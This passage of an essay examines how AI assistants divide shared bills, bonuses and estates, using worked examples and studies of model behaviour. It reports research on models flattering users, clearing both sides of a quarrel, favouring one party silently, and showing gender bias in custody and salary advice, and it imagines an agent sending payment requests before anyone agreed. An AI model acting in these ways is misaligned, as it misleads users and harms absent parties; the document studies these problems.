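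A model can divide the money equally and still leave people with unequal totals. In some of Hosseini and Khanna's other problems, people had to divide both money and objects, and everyone valued the objects the same way. All the models except GPT-4o split the money equally. Suppose two friends win a bicycle worth $1,000, another worth $600, and $400 in cash. If they take one bicycle and $200 each, one ends up with $1,200 and the other with $800. Giving all the cash to the friend with the cheaper bicycle would leave both with $1,000.

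The claim that models neglect equality is therefore mainly about how satisfied people are with what they get, while the claim that models favour equality is mainly about equal treatment or equal amounts of money, so both can be true of the same model.

The information in the prompt also affects how models divide resources. Lukk's models usually gave equal amounts when only the names differed, but not when one person had lost a job and another had quit. The agents that usually divided credit equally also gave some weight to who had risked more. These results suggest that many models start from an equal split when a problem has no numbers to maximise, and that some facts move them further from it than others.

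Finally, the studies give models different tasks. GPT-4o performed very differently when writing a division than when picking one, and the models in Han and colleagues' study judged divisions from the point of view of someone affected by them. A model that is strict about its own share may still propose unequal shares for other people.

### Bills, bonuses and estates

It is hard to predict from these studies what an assistant would do with the holiday house. Most involve numbered objects, pirates or strangers asking for money, and usually state everyone's preferences in points. Ana, Ben and Chloe would more likely write that Ana left early and that Ben is a bit short this month. Few studies vary what people contributed, what they need or how they are related, and hardly any combine these.

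Another limitation is the age of the models. GPT-4o, which appears in three of the four main studies, dates from 2024. Newer models are better at searching through possible divisions, so they may overlook fewer equitable ones. Their standards may have changed less. Cookson and colleagues expect patterns shared across models to persist, because they may come from similar training data, and Han and colleagues found that more capable models were no closer to people's judgements. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) studies current models, including GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it concerns whether a task should go to a person or an AI.

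There is little evidence on everyday cases. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, a realistic divorce case under Czech law, but they designed it to detect gender bias, not to find out which basis of division the models prefer.

The AI company Opper has published four models' votes on which of a dead farmer's three children most deserved to inherit the farm. Three chose Anna, the 17-year-old daughter, who planned to sell it to pay for her studies. GPT-5.4 switched its vote to Anna because her two brothers had already been to university with their parents' help, and it gave less weight to the care one of them had given their father. That is a reasonable argument about fairness over a lifetime, but the evidence is limited to one question put to four models. If the farmer left a will, the answer might also have to start with the will.

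Many of these tests also kept the models from responding as a careful assistant might. Zhao and colleagues accepted only the letter A or B, and Cookson and colleagues accepted only a list of who got what. A model that would normally have asked whether the farmer left a will, or offered Grace and Hugo two possible divisions, could not. To learn what an assistant would do with the holiday house, researchers could give it the friends' story in ordinary prose, then add Ana's two nights, the three incomes and an earlier agreement one at a time. They would need to record which facts changed how the assistant split the bill and whether it mentioned that there was a choice to make.

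## Impartiality between the person asking and everyone else

When the story of the holiday house reaches an assistant in ordinary prose, one of the three friends has to tell it. The other two are absent parties, people whom the split affects but who aren't in the conversation. An impartial assistant gives their interests the same weight as those of the person typing. That suggests a test with two parts:

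- If a different party tells the same facts, the split should not change.
- If an irrelevant trait changes, such as someone's gender, the split should not change either.

Suppose Ana and Ben each send the assistant a message listing everyone's nights and incomes. If it recommends a split by nights when Ana asks, she owes $240. If it recommends a split by income when Ben asks, she owes $600. Each answer is defensible alone, but an assistant that gives both is favouring whoever asks. (Models can also answer the same message differently on different occasions, so anyone measuring this needs many repetitions.)

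An assistant can pass the test and still give bad advice. One that splits everything equally will always pass, because it considers only the number of people. Somebody also has to decide which traits are irrelevant. A broken ankle has nothing to do with Ana's share of the electricity, but it matters when the friends choose bedrooms. Who is asking should also matter in one respect, because Ana can offer to pay more than she owes, but Ben can't make that offer for her.

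### Honest people who claim too much

The test assumes that both people give the same facts, which they rarely do, even when they are honest. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much responsibility each spouse had for activities such as making breakfast and shopping. The two spouses' estimates of their own shares typically added up to more than 100%. They also claimed too much responsibility for causing arguments, though to a lesser extent, so they weren't simply boasting.

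The couples answered by marking a point on a line between "primarily wife" and "primarily husband". In a pilot test they had given percentages, which they remembered and argued about afterwards. An assistant that collects percentages from a couple and reads them out could start the same argument.

Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016), in *Many hands make overlooked work*, attribute overclaiming partly to people's focus on their own contributions. They predicted more overclaiming in larger groups, where there is more of other people's work to overlook. According to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40*, members' claimed shares of the work added up to more than 140% in some teams of eight or more. UCLA Anderson Review's *Overclaiming credit* adds that people know how much work they did but are less clear about how much others did.

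Overclaiming can distort a split even if the assistant favours nobody. Suppose Jonas, Kavya and Lin share a $6,000 bonus by contribution. Jonas believes he did 50% of the work, Kavya believes she did 45%, and Lin believes she did 40%, for a total of 135%. If only one of them asks, the assistant might accept that person's figure and divide the rest equally between the other two.

| Who asks | Jonas gets | Kavya gets | Lin gets |
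|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Kavya | $1,650 | $2,700 | $1,650 |
| Lin | $1,800 | $1,800 | $2,400 |
| All three, with claims scaled down to 100% | $2,222 | $2,000 | $1,778 |

Each party gets the most by being the one who asks the assistant. Scaling down everyone's claims to fit what is available removes that advantage, but it still rewards whoever exaggerates most. For this reason, Spliddit's users rate only their colleagues' contributions.

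Chicago Booth Review's *Why teams overinflate their contributions* reports that people overclaimed less if they first estimated how much others had contributed, or just listed the other members' names. An assistant could ask Jonas what Kavya and Lin did before it asks what he did.

### Reading the same file differently

People can disagree about what is fair even when they have identical information. The economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file on a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. On average, the motorcyclists' idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher than the drivers'.

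The participants seem to have read the file with their own side in mind. 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading it, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. In another experiment, asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures from 35% to 4%.

Ana and Ben may therefore sincerely disagree about whether nights or income is the obvious basis. An assistant has no money at stake, so it could in principle read the facts like the participants who did not yet know their roles. Whether it does depends on how much it tries to please the person asking.

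### Siding with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured it in 11 AI models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

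Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with an affirming or a critical AI. The table shows how affirmation changed participants' average ratings, compared with criticism.

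| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| First imagined conflict study | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Second imagined conflict study | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. One possible reason is that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A flatmate who complains to an affirming assistant about the cleaning might become more certain they are right and less willing to renegotiate.

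These experiments compare affirmation with criticism, so they don't show how either compares with a neutral reply. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with 1,099 people in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. After a single conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at considering that person's perspective, than people who had talked to a neutral one. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. But they also noticed that people often took neutral replies as approval. An assistant that merely avoids taking sides may still leave Ana thinking it agrees with her.

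Users are poor judges of whether an assistant is impartial. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people found an AI less respectful and less satisfying when it was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. A company that relies on users' ratings could easily make its assistant less fair to absent parties, who can't rate it.

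### The same quarrel from both sides

The Reddit verdicts are an imperfect standard for judging sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found that when the forum's top comment and an AI model both blamed the poster, survey participants still 27% of the time thought the poster was not in the wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model both sides of a conflict and checking whether its answers are consistent.

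In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave each model both parties' versions of 1,000 conflicts, in separate conversations, and asked whether the narrator was at fault. They tested the consumer apps most people use and the programming interfaces developers use. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators in the same conflict.

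| Model | Cleared both in the consumer app | Cleared both through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Three of the four models were less impartial in the consumer app than through the programming interface. Most research on sycophancy uses the programming interface, so it may overstate how impartial the apps are.

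However, the figures may overstate how much the models favour the narrator. The models had only two answers to choose from, so a model that found little fault with either person would clear both. The two versions also did not always contain the same details. In one example, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. The mother describes this as "a much-needed night with my coworkers". People do tell stories this way, so the test is realistic, but a model that clears both may have responded to the different details rather than to who was talking.

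Isley and colleagues separated the two by having models judge each conflict in the author's words and again in a neutral third-person version with the same facts. They scored a case 1 if the model blamed the author less in the author's own version, 0 if it blamed the author more, and 0.5 if its judgement stayed the same. An average of 0.5 means no overall lean. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so the share of cases leaning towards the author was 12 percentage points higher than the share leaning the other way.

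The two studies used different models and questions, so they aren't directly comparable. But together they suggest that newer models may not favour people merely for saying "I", and that the narrator's choice of details may be the larger problem.

Tone can still change a judgement. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to engage more warmly with the author's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When it made its judgement first and then reworded the reply, the reply became much warmer but its score was only 0.48. An assistant could do the same by working out a split for parties A, B and C before writing to Ana, who is party A.

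Cautious wording alone does not make advice impartial. *What Did They Mean?*, a 2026 study of ambiguous social situations, found that 63 of 72 AI responses used words such as "maybe" but still built their advice around one interpretation. If Jonas's assistant writes "I've only heard your side" and then awards him $3,000, his colleagues are no better off than if it had left out the caveat.

### When a name changes the split

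The second part of the test concerns traits such as gender. In an early study, *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024), Levy, Adler and colleagues swapped the names in 29 disagreements between married couples and asked 13 models who was right. All the models favoured women's names most and men's names least. Those models are now old and had to pick a winner.

More recent studies measure how models divide time and money. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked four models to divide parenting time after a divorce under Czech law. One parent always had a problem, such as heavy drinking, hidden debts or violence. In one version of the case the parents were Adam and Eve, and in the other they were Parent 1 and Parent 2. This is the average share of parenting time that each model gave to the parent with the problem:

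| Model | Adam | Parent 1 | Eve | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 39% | 41% | 42% |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam. But Eve had also taken parental leave and earned less, so gender wasn't the only difference between them. Comparing her with Parent 2, whose circumstances were identical, is more informative. The name Eve raised her share of the time by about 14 percentage points with Claude, by 3 or 4 with Gemini and GPT-5 nano, and not at all with Llama.

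When Eve had repeatedly hurt Adam, Claude gave her 68% of the parenting time on average, while a violent Parent 2 got 30%. Claude may sometimes have reported the wrong parent's share rather than favored Eve, since 68% is close to the 70% that the other parent got in the neutral version. The researchers generally didn't keep the models' full answers, so this is hard to check. They also describe their results as preliminary and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

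The evidence on pay is stronger and points the other way. In the larger experiment in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (October 2026), four models answered 80,000 queries about candidates who differed only in their names and pronouns. All four set higher salary targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594.

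The models' advice on what to negotiate for also differed by gender. It gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation help a higher priority for men, though no candidate had expressed a preference or mentioned children. This could affect how couples later split the bills and the housework, because their income gap will be larger if the wife asks her employer for shorter hours and the husband asks his for more money.

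Models may therefore favour women when dividing parenting time and men when recommending pay. Both tendencies fit the traditional view that mothers look after children and fathers earn money. An average across all topics could make a model look impartial because the two biases cancel out.

An assistant can also favour the person with better documentation. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), a professor and a student were both injured in a dispute. When Claude and Qwen offered protective advice to only one of them, they chose the person with a medical report of bruises over the one with an undocumented fracture, whichever of them was the professor. An assistant can reasonably give weight to evidence, but a flatmate who photographs every receipt hasn't necessarily paid the most.

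### Adviser, neutral helper and representative

So far, being impartial has meant giving everyone the same answer. But Ana might not ask what is fair. She might ask how to persuade Ben and Chloe to split the bill by nights, and a useful answer to that has to take her side. What an assistant owes the absent parties depends on which of three roles it has:

- An adviser helps one party decide what to do.
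- A neutral helper works for all the parties together.
- A representative negotiates with the others on one party's behalf.

In Priya and Tom's flat, the large room is worth $1,100 a month to Priya and $1,000 to Tom, so if she takes it, any rent for it between those figures is envy-free.

| Role | Working for Priya | Working for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, asked what rent is fair | $1,000 to $1,100 | $1,000 to $1,100 |
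| Neutral helper | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| Representative, opening offer | $1,000 | $1,100 |

The representative's offer should change with the client. Impartiality here means working equally hard and honestly for whichever party it represents. A representative that asked for less money because its client was a woman would fail this version of the test by treating its own client unfairly.

### The case for openly taking the user's side

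Many people who ask an assistant for help are bad at standing up for themselves. Omar, whose manager gave him the filing and Nadia the biggest client, may find it hard to explain why a bonus based on sales is unfair. If the assistant keeps presenting Nadia's side, it helps the person who already has the advantage. Nadia can also ask an assistant for help. The manager knows to allow for bias in a message from Omar that openly argues for his own interests, which is harder to do with a biased answer that claims to be neutral.

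This resembles the argument for having lawyers, but in court both sides can have one and a judge hears them both, while flatmates have no judge. Tom may not know that Priya had help, let alone think of getting his own. Even open support might make Priya so sure of her position that she refuses a reasonable compromise.

An adviser can meet much of this objection by separating the question of what is fair from how to argue. It can tell Priya that any rent from $1,000 to $1,100 is envy-free, and then help her argue for $1,000. It should not help her falsely tell Tom that an impartial AI has calculated $1,000 as the only fair rent, or pretend that the room is worth only $1,010 to her.

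The adviser should also tell Priya what Tom is likely to say. This is fair to Tom and useful to Priya, since Babcock and Loewenstein's participants settled far more often after considering the weaknesses in their own case. If Priya has left out something important, such as a promise that Tom could have the large room, it is better for her to remember it before she sends the message.

### Working for everyone in the chat

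A neutral helper should ask Priya and Tom the same questions, show them the same calculation, and not let whoever types first choose the basis for the division. It should also tell them when it is choosing between their positions.

Models may not be impartial unprompted. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from two people with equal authority. The models followed one person and ignored the other in 45% of responses, compromised in 30% and gave separate answers in 23%. In a conflict over market interests, even the compromises leaned towards the buyer 62% of the time. Across all the conflicts, the one-sided responses split about evenly between the two sides, so the models looked balanced overall despite favouring a particular side in individual conflicts.

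An assistant asked to be neutral may also have helped one of the parties before. If Priya spent last week asking the same assistant how to get the large room cheaply, and it remembers those conversations, Tom should know that before he relies on it. The simplest solution is to start a new conversation without access to her earlier ones.

Treating everyone in the chat alike doesn't protect people outside it. Grace and Hugo might ask an assistant to divide their father's money and agree that Iris, who lives abroad, should get less. The assistant could be impartial between the two of them and still help them take money that belongs to her. It should remind them that Iris has to agree to any cut in her share.

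### Negotiating for one party

A representative may keep some information private. It doesn't have to tell Tom that Priya would pay $1,100, just as she wouldn't have to if she were negotiating in person. But it should say whom it represents, not lie, and respect prior claims, including any promise Priya has made about the room.

These limits may not be enough if Tom is negotiating alone. If he accepts the representative's first offer, Priya pays $1,000 for her room and he pays $800 for his. That is $50 a month, or $600 a year, more than he would pay under the neutral helper's split. The representative could tell him that it is acting for Priya and that he may want his own advice. It should also check how hard Priya wants it to bargain, because she might prefer to pay $1,050 and live with somebody who doesn't feel cheated.

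## Whether to answer, show assumptions, ask or leave the decision to the parties

An assistant can be impartial between Ana, Ben and Chloe and still pick a basis for the split that none of them would have chosen, so it also has to decide how much of the choice to leave to them. Suppose Ben asks it to split the $1,200 for the holiday house fairly, and mentions how long everyone stayed and what everyone earns. The assistant could follow any of these five policies.

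| Policy | Reply to Ben |
|---|---|
| Apply one rule silently | "$400 each." |
| Apply one rule and state the assumption | "$400 each, if you want equal shares regardless of nights and income." |
| Show two or three splits | The splits by headcount, nights and income, with a reason for each |
| Ask first | "Did you agree on a split before you booked?" |
| Leave the decision to the parties | The arguments for each basis, no recommendation, and an offer to calculate whatever the three friends choose |

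### Giving a single answer

The case for replying "$400 each" is that it gives Ben the number he wanted. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and should avoid asking trivial questions.

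Ben can't see what the assistant did with the facts he gave it. The assistant may have decided that Ana's early departure didn't matter, or it may have overlooked it. If Ben forwards the figure, Ana may take it for the result of a calculation. She would then pay $160 more than under the split by nights without learning that there was a choice to make.

Stating an assumption takes only a few extra words and removes most of this problem, so leaving it out is hard to defend unless every plausible basis gives the same shares. An assistant can't state every assumption, and a long list of caveats would hide the important one. It should state the assumption that affects the most money, which here is the choice of basis. The statement should also give the other parties something specific to dispute. "This ignores the fact that Ana left early, which would bring her share down to $240" is more useful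 to Ana than "I have assumed an equal split".

Even a clearly labelled assumption can influence people, because their estimates tend to move towards the first number they see. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65.

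An assistant's figure is likely to influence people more than a number from a spun wheel, since they have some reason to trust it. Suppose Chloe thinks Ana should pay about $400 but isn't sure. If Chloe first sees $600 and moves a quarter of the way towards it, she ends up at $450. If she first sees $240 and does the same, she ends up at $360. The $90 difference comes entirely from which split the assistant mentioned first.

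### Showing two or three splits

Showing several splits reduces the influence of any single number, and Ben doesn't have to wait for a second reply. Listing the options may also improve the assistant's answer. In Hosseini and Khanna's tests, GPT-4o often picked an equitable division from a list after failing to come up with it on its own.

But a list of options can cause an argument that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The three friends might each have paid $400 without objecting. Once they see the list, Ana knows that she could have paid $240, and Ben that he could have paid $300. It seems right that Ana should know this if the bill is large, but the friends might have been happier with a single figure for a small one.

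The assistant also influences the result by choosing which options to list, because people often treat the middle one as the reasonable compromise. If Ana's possible bills are $240, $400 and $600, the middle one is $400. Suppose the assistant replaces the split by income with the other split by use, which divides each night's cost among the people who slept there. Ana's possible bills are then $200, $240 and $400, and the middle one is $240.

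The assistant can limit this influence by including every basis that one of the parties could defend using the facts in the request. Ben mentioned both nights and incomes, so the list should include both, even if the assistant thinks it odd for friends to split a holiday's cost by income. The reasons for each basis should be about equally long and persuasive. If two bases give the same shares, the assistant can combine them.

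### Asking first

By asking a single question, the assistant could learn a fact that it would otherwise have left out of a list of options. For example, if the friends agreed in March to pay a third each, that agreement probably settles the matter, and a careful comparison of three other splits would only confuse things.

However, Ben has to read and answer each question, and he may give up if there are several. He may not know the answers. People's answers can also depend on how a question is worded, as they did in the experiment with the pirates' treasure.

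The larger danger is that asking a question lets the person typing choose the basis for everyone. If the assistant asks Ben whether income should count, he stands to gain $100 over an equal split by saying yes. It is safer to ask about a fact the others can check, such as whether the group agreed on anything before booking. Ben could still lie, but Ana and Chloe would know.

In a 2025 study, Omar Shaikh and colleagues found that AI models were three times less likely to ask for clarification in conversations with people than people were with each other. This suggests that the models asked too few questions, though newer models may ask more often. The right number of questions also depends on the task, so asking less often than people do isn't always a mistake.

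A model that answers too early may also have trouble correcting itself later. Philippe Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations in which users gave instructions either all at once or in pieces. On average, performance on six kinds of task was 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces. The models tended to guess at the missing details, attempt a full answer and then rely too heavily on it. An assistant that has already told Ben "$400 each" might likewise stay too close to that figure when he adds that Ana left early.

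This finding also suggests a risk in asking questions, because each one spreads the facts over more messages. But the models did nearly as well as usual when the same pieces of information arrived together in one message. After Ben answers, the assistant should put all the facts together and recalculate the split from the start, instead of adjusting its first attempt.

Some evidence suggests that users welcome good questions. Shirley Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with AI models. A model trained to collaborate over several messages, partly by asking questions, raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. However, writing a document takes long enough for a good question to save time later. Someone who wants to split a lunch bill at the till might not welcome questions as much.

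### When a question is worth asking

These costs and benefits suggest a rule. An assistant should ask before it answers when three conditions hold:

1. Plausible bases give very different shares.
2. The difference matters to the people involved.
3. One answer would probably settle the basis.

The holiday house easily meets the first two conditions. Ana's bill ranges from $240 to $600 and Ben's from $300 to $480, a difference of 6% of monthly income for each of them. Whether it meets the third depends on what the assistant asks. A one-word answer to "Did you agree on a split before you booked?" could settle the matter, but "What does everybody think is fair?" would probably get three different answers.

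Now suppose the same friends have lunch for $30. Ana's food cost $8, Ben's $10 and Chloe's $12. Ana would pay $8 if each friend paid for their own food, $10 if they split the bill equally and $15 if they split it by income. Her largest possible share is nearly twice her smallest, so the first condition arguably holds here too, but the difference is only $7. The assistant should just say "$10 each, if you're splitting it equally."

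A rough calculation supports the same advice. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the friends had agreed to pay for what they used, and that an equal split is right otherwise. If they had agreed to that, splitting the house equally would overcharge Ana by $160, so the expected overcharge is 0.3 × $160 = $48. For the lunch, it is 0.3 × $2 = $0.60. A question that takes a minute to answer is worth asking about the house but probably not about the lunch.

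When some of the conditions fail, the assistant can fall back on another policy:

| Situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| All plausible bases give about the same shares | Give the split |
| The shares differ, but little is at stake | Give one split and state the assumption |
| The shares differ, a lot is at stake, and one answer would settle the basis | Ask |
| The shares differ, a lot is at stake, and no single answer would settle the basis | Show two or three splits and let the parties choose |

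The assistant should often leave decisions about team credit to the parties. If it asks Jonas how much each person contributed to the project, it gets his opinion, and Kavya and Lin have their own. With inheritances, the assistant should usually ask a question before answering, since asking whether there is a will can rule out most of the alternatives.

One weakness of this rule is that the assistant has to guess what is plausible and how much the money matters to people it knows little about. A $15 lunch that Ana would barely notice could be a real expense for somebody waiting for payday. If Ben mentions that he is short this month, the assistant should be more willing to ask. It will sometimes guess wrong, but an unnecessary question usually does less damage than a wrong basis for the split that nobody notices.

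The assistant can also combine the policies. If it thinks there is a fair chance that the friends never discussed the bill, it can ask Ben whether they had an agreement and show the three splits in the same message, so that he has something useful whatever his answer is.

### Leaving the decision to the parties

An assistant that leaves the decision to the three friends should still calculate the splits, explain the reasons for each and help them choose. Replying only "Fairness is subjective, so you should talk to your friends" is a polite refusal that leaves Ben no better informed than when he asked.

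The assistant could have each friend say privately which splits they would accept. Suppose Ana would accept a split by headcount or by nights, while Ben and Chloe would accept a split by headcount or by income. Only the split by headcount is acceptable to all three, so they can settle on $400 each, even though it is probably nobody's favourite. This can fail if someone pretends to accept only the split that suits them best, and sometimes there will be no split that everyone accepts.

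The main reason to leave the decision to the friends is that it's their money and their friendship. They know more about each other than they could fit in a message, and they have to live with the result. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* makes a similar argument on a much larger scale. If the company trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same concern could apply to a bill as small as Ben's, because people may send an assistant millions of similar requests.

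Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". Ana's share of the bill isn't within Ben's purview alone, so respect for autonomy supports leaving the decision to all three friends, even though only Ben is talking to Claude.

However, people often ask an assistant because they have already failed to agree. If it hands the decision back, the result may depend on who is most stubborn, or on Ana having the only car. If Ben asked for a recommendation, withholding one is also unhelpful. The assistant can give him an opinion without presenting it as a fact, for example by saying "I'd suggest $400 each, because you all had the house for the whole stay, but Ana could reasonably object".

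OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives an example of what to do when a user insists on an answer to a contested question. The assistant says it is flipping an imaginary coin, then answers "yes". A coin flip would be a poor way to decide whether Ana owes $240 or $600, unless all three friends had agreed to it.

### A poor reply and a better one

Suppose Ben's message says that the house cost $1,200, that Ana was there for two nights and the others for four, and that Ana earns twice as much as either of them. He asks for a fair split. Here is a poor reply:

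> The fairest split is $600 for Ana and $300 each for you and Chloe, since Ana earns twice as much as either of you.

The arithmetic is correct and the reply gives a reason, but it presents one basis for the split as a fact, and that basis is the cheapest for Ben. It leaves out the nights, which Ana would certainly have mentioned. Ben can now show her the figure as an impartial judgement.

Here is a better one:

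> Did the three of you agree on a split before you booked? If so, I'd start from that. If not, here are three reasonable options:
>
> - An equal split is $400 each, since the house was available to all of you for the whole stay.
> - A split by nights is $240 for Ana and $480 each for you and Chloe, since Ana stayed half as many nights.
> - A split by income is $600 for Ana and $300 each for you and Chloe, so you'd each pay the same fraction of your income.
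>
> Ana and Chloe should see these before you settle on one. I can write them a short message if you like.

This reply takes perhaps 20 seconds longer to read. Its question concerns a fact that Ana and Chloe can confirm, and a "yes" would make the rest unnecessary. The reply isn't perfectly neutral, because it lists the equal split first, though some option has to come first. If Ben writes back that he just wants a number, the assistant can tell him "$400 each, if you split it equally" and remind him that Ana might bring up her two nights.

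### What the developers' documents say

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults in the first version of the Spec, from May 2024, which included asking clarifying questions when necessary and encouraging fairness. In the more detailed October 2025 version, OpenAI wanted the assistant to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can" when a user's intent is unclear, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. A list of three splits is robust in this sense because it is useful whichever basis Ben had in mind.

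The example in that version closest to Ben's request is a question about whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The recommended answer mentions that richer people can usually afford to contribute more, then gives the case against raising their taxes. This approach suits Ben's request reasonably well, but unlike a user asking about tax policy, Ben has to send a bill that evening.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, which keeps most of this guidance. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the old one. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely meanings where it can and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check with the user if it expects they might regret the request on reflection. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), the model should state its assumption or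 ask when matters are unclear, sensitive or costly. Replying "$400 each" with no explanation would be hard to reconcile with that, at least for a bill as large as $1,200.

KIberblick also reports that, under the new version's guidance on memory, the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. For recurring bills, this means that if the friends split one lunch equally, the assistant should not assume they want to split every lunch equally.

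The guidance on fairness has become less explicit. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness isn't one of them. The closest is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. But norms help little when they conflict, as they might for the two sisters who run a bakery.

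Another passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant would be doing this if it chose the income split because it guessed that Ben would like it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A company could therefore use an OpenAI model to build a bill-splitting app that always divides equally. That seems acceptable if the app tells its users.

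Anthropic relies less on rules and generally prefers to cultivate good judgement, which can adapt to new situations, though it accepts that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It would be too literal to divide 1,200 by three without considering the other facts Ben gave, and too liberal to draw up a contract for all the friends' future holidays. Askell and colleagues also distinguish people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as Ben, from people whose interests it should consider, such as Ana, even though she can't give it instructions.

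Askell and colleagues use "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of correct values. This definition gives Claude a reason to think about Ana, but doesn't determine whether Claude should be egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian about her bill.

The constitution's account of helpfulness has no rule for dividing shared resources, and neither does the new Spec's guidance as Mowshowitz and the news reports describe it. A model has to work one out from general advice about ambiguity, autonomy and other people's interests. Examples would help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new ones have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The holiday house case would be a better test, because two thoughtful readers of either document could disagree about what to tell Ben.

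A model also may not follow its published instructions. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are averages over every kind of instruction, so the rate for requests like Ben's could be much higher or lower.

### When the assistant can send the money

In the examples so far, Ben could ignore a bad answer because it was only a suggestion. But some assistants can act as agents, which carry out tasks such as sending an invoice or making a payment. If Ben tells an agent to "sort out the house money", it might choose the income split and send Ana a request for $600 before anyone has discussed it.

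The agent could cancel the request a minute later, but Ana would already have seen the number and might wonder why Ben had sent it. A payment can be harder to undo, because if the agent pays Chloe too much from Ben's account, Ben has to ask her to return it. So an agent should sometimes ask when a chat assistant could just state its assumption.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec required an agent and its user to agree in advance on the limits of what the agent may do. In one example, an agent asked to book a trip to London first lists the flights, hotel and transfers it plans to book, suggests a budget of $4,000 and asks for confirmation. For the holiday house, Ben's agent could show him the basis for the division, each person's amount and the message it intends to send, so that he can correct them all at once.

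However, Ben's approval covers only his own money. He can authorise the agent to pay his share or send a polite request, but he can't agree to the income split on Ana's behalf. If the friends had a shared holiday account, the agent should get everyone's consent before paying anyone from it. Under the 2025 Spec's stricter rule for personal disputes, the assistant can suggest what a user might say to a peer, but it must never contact the peer on its own initiative.

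The new Spec has expanded guidance on side effects, but Mowshowitz notes that users can now explicitly override the principle on controlling them, which used to have the highest level of authority. Ben might therefore be able to tell the agent to send requests without checking with him first. That would be reasonable if the friends have already agreed on a basis, but otherwise he is effectively asking the agent to choose one and announce it in his name.

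A message can also reveal too much. KIberblick cites an example from the new Spec in which the model must not mention a user's pregnancy in a draft to her colleagues. Similarly, if Ben has told his agent about his debts, the agent should not send Ana an invoice that says "adjusted for Ben's financial situation". It can request an amount, name the basis that the friends agreed on and let Ben decide whether to explain his reasons.

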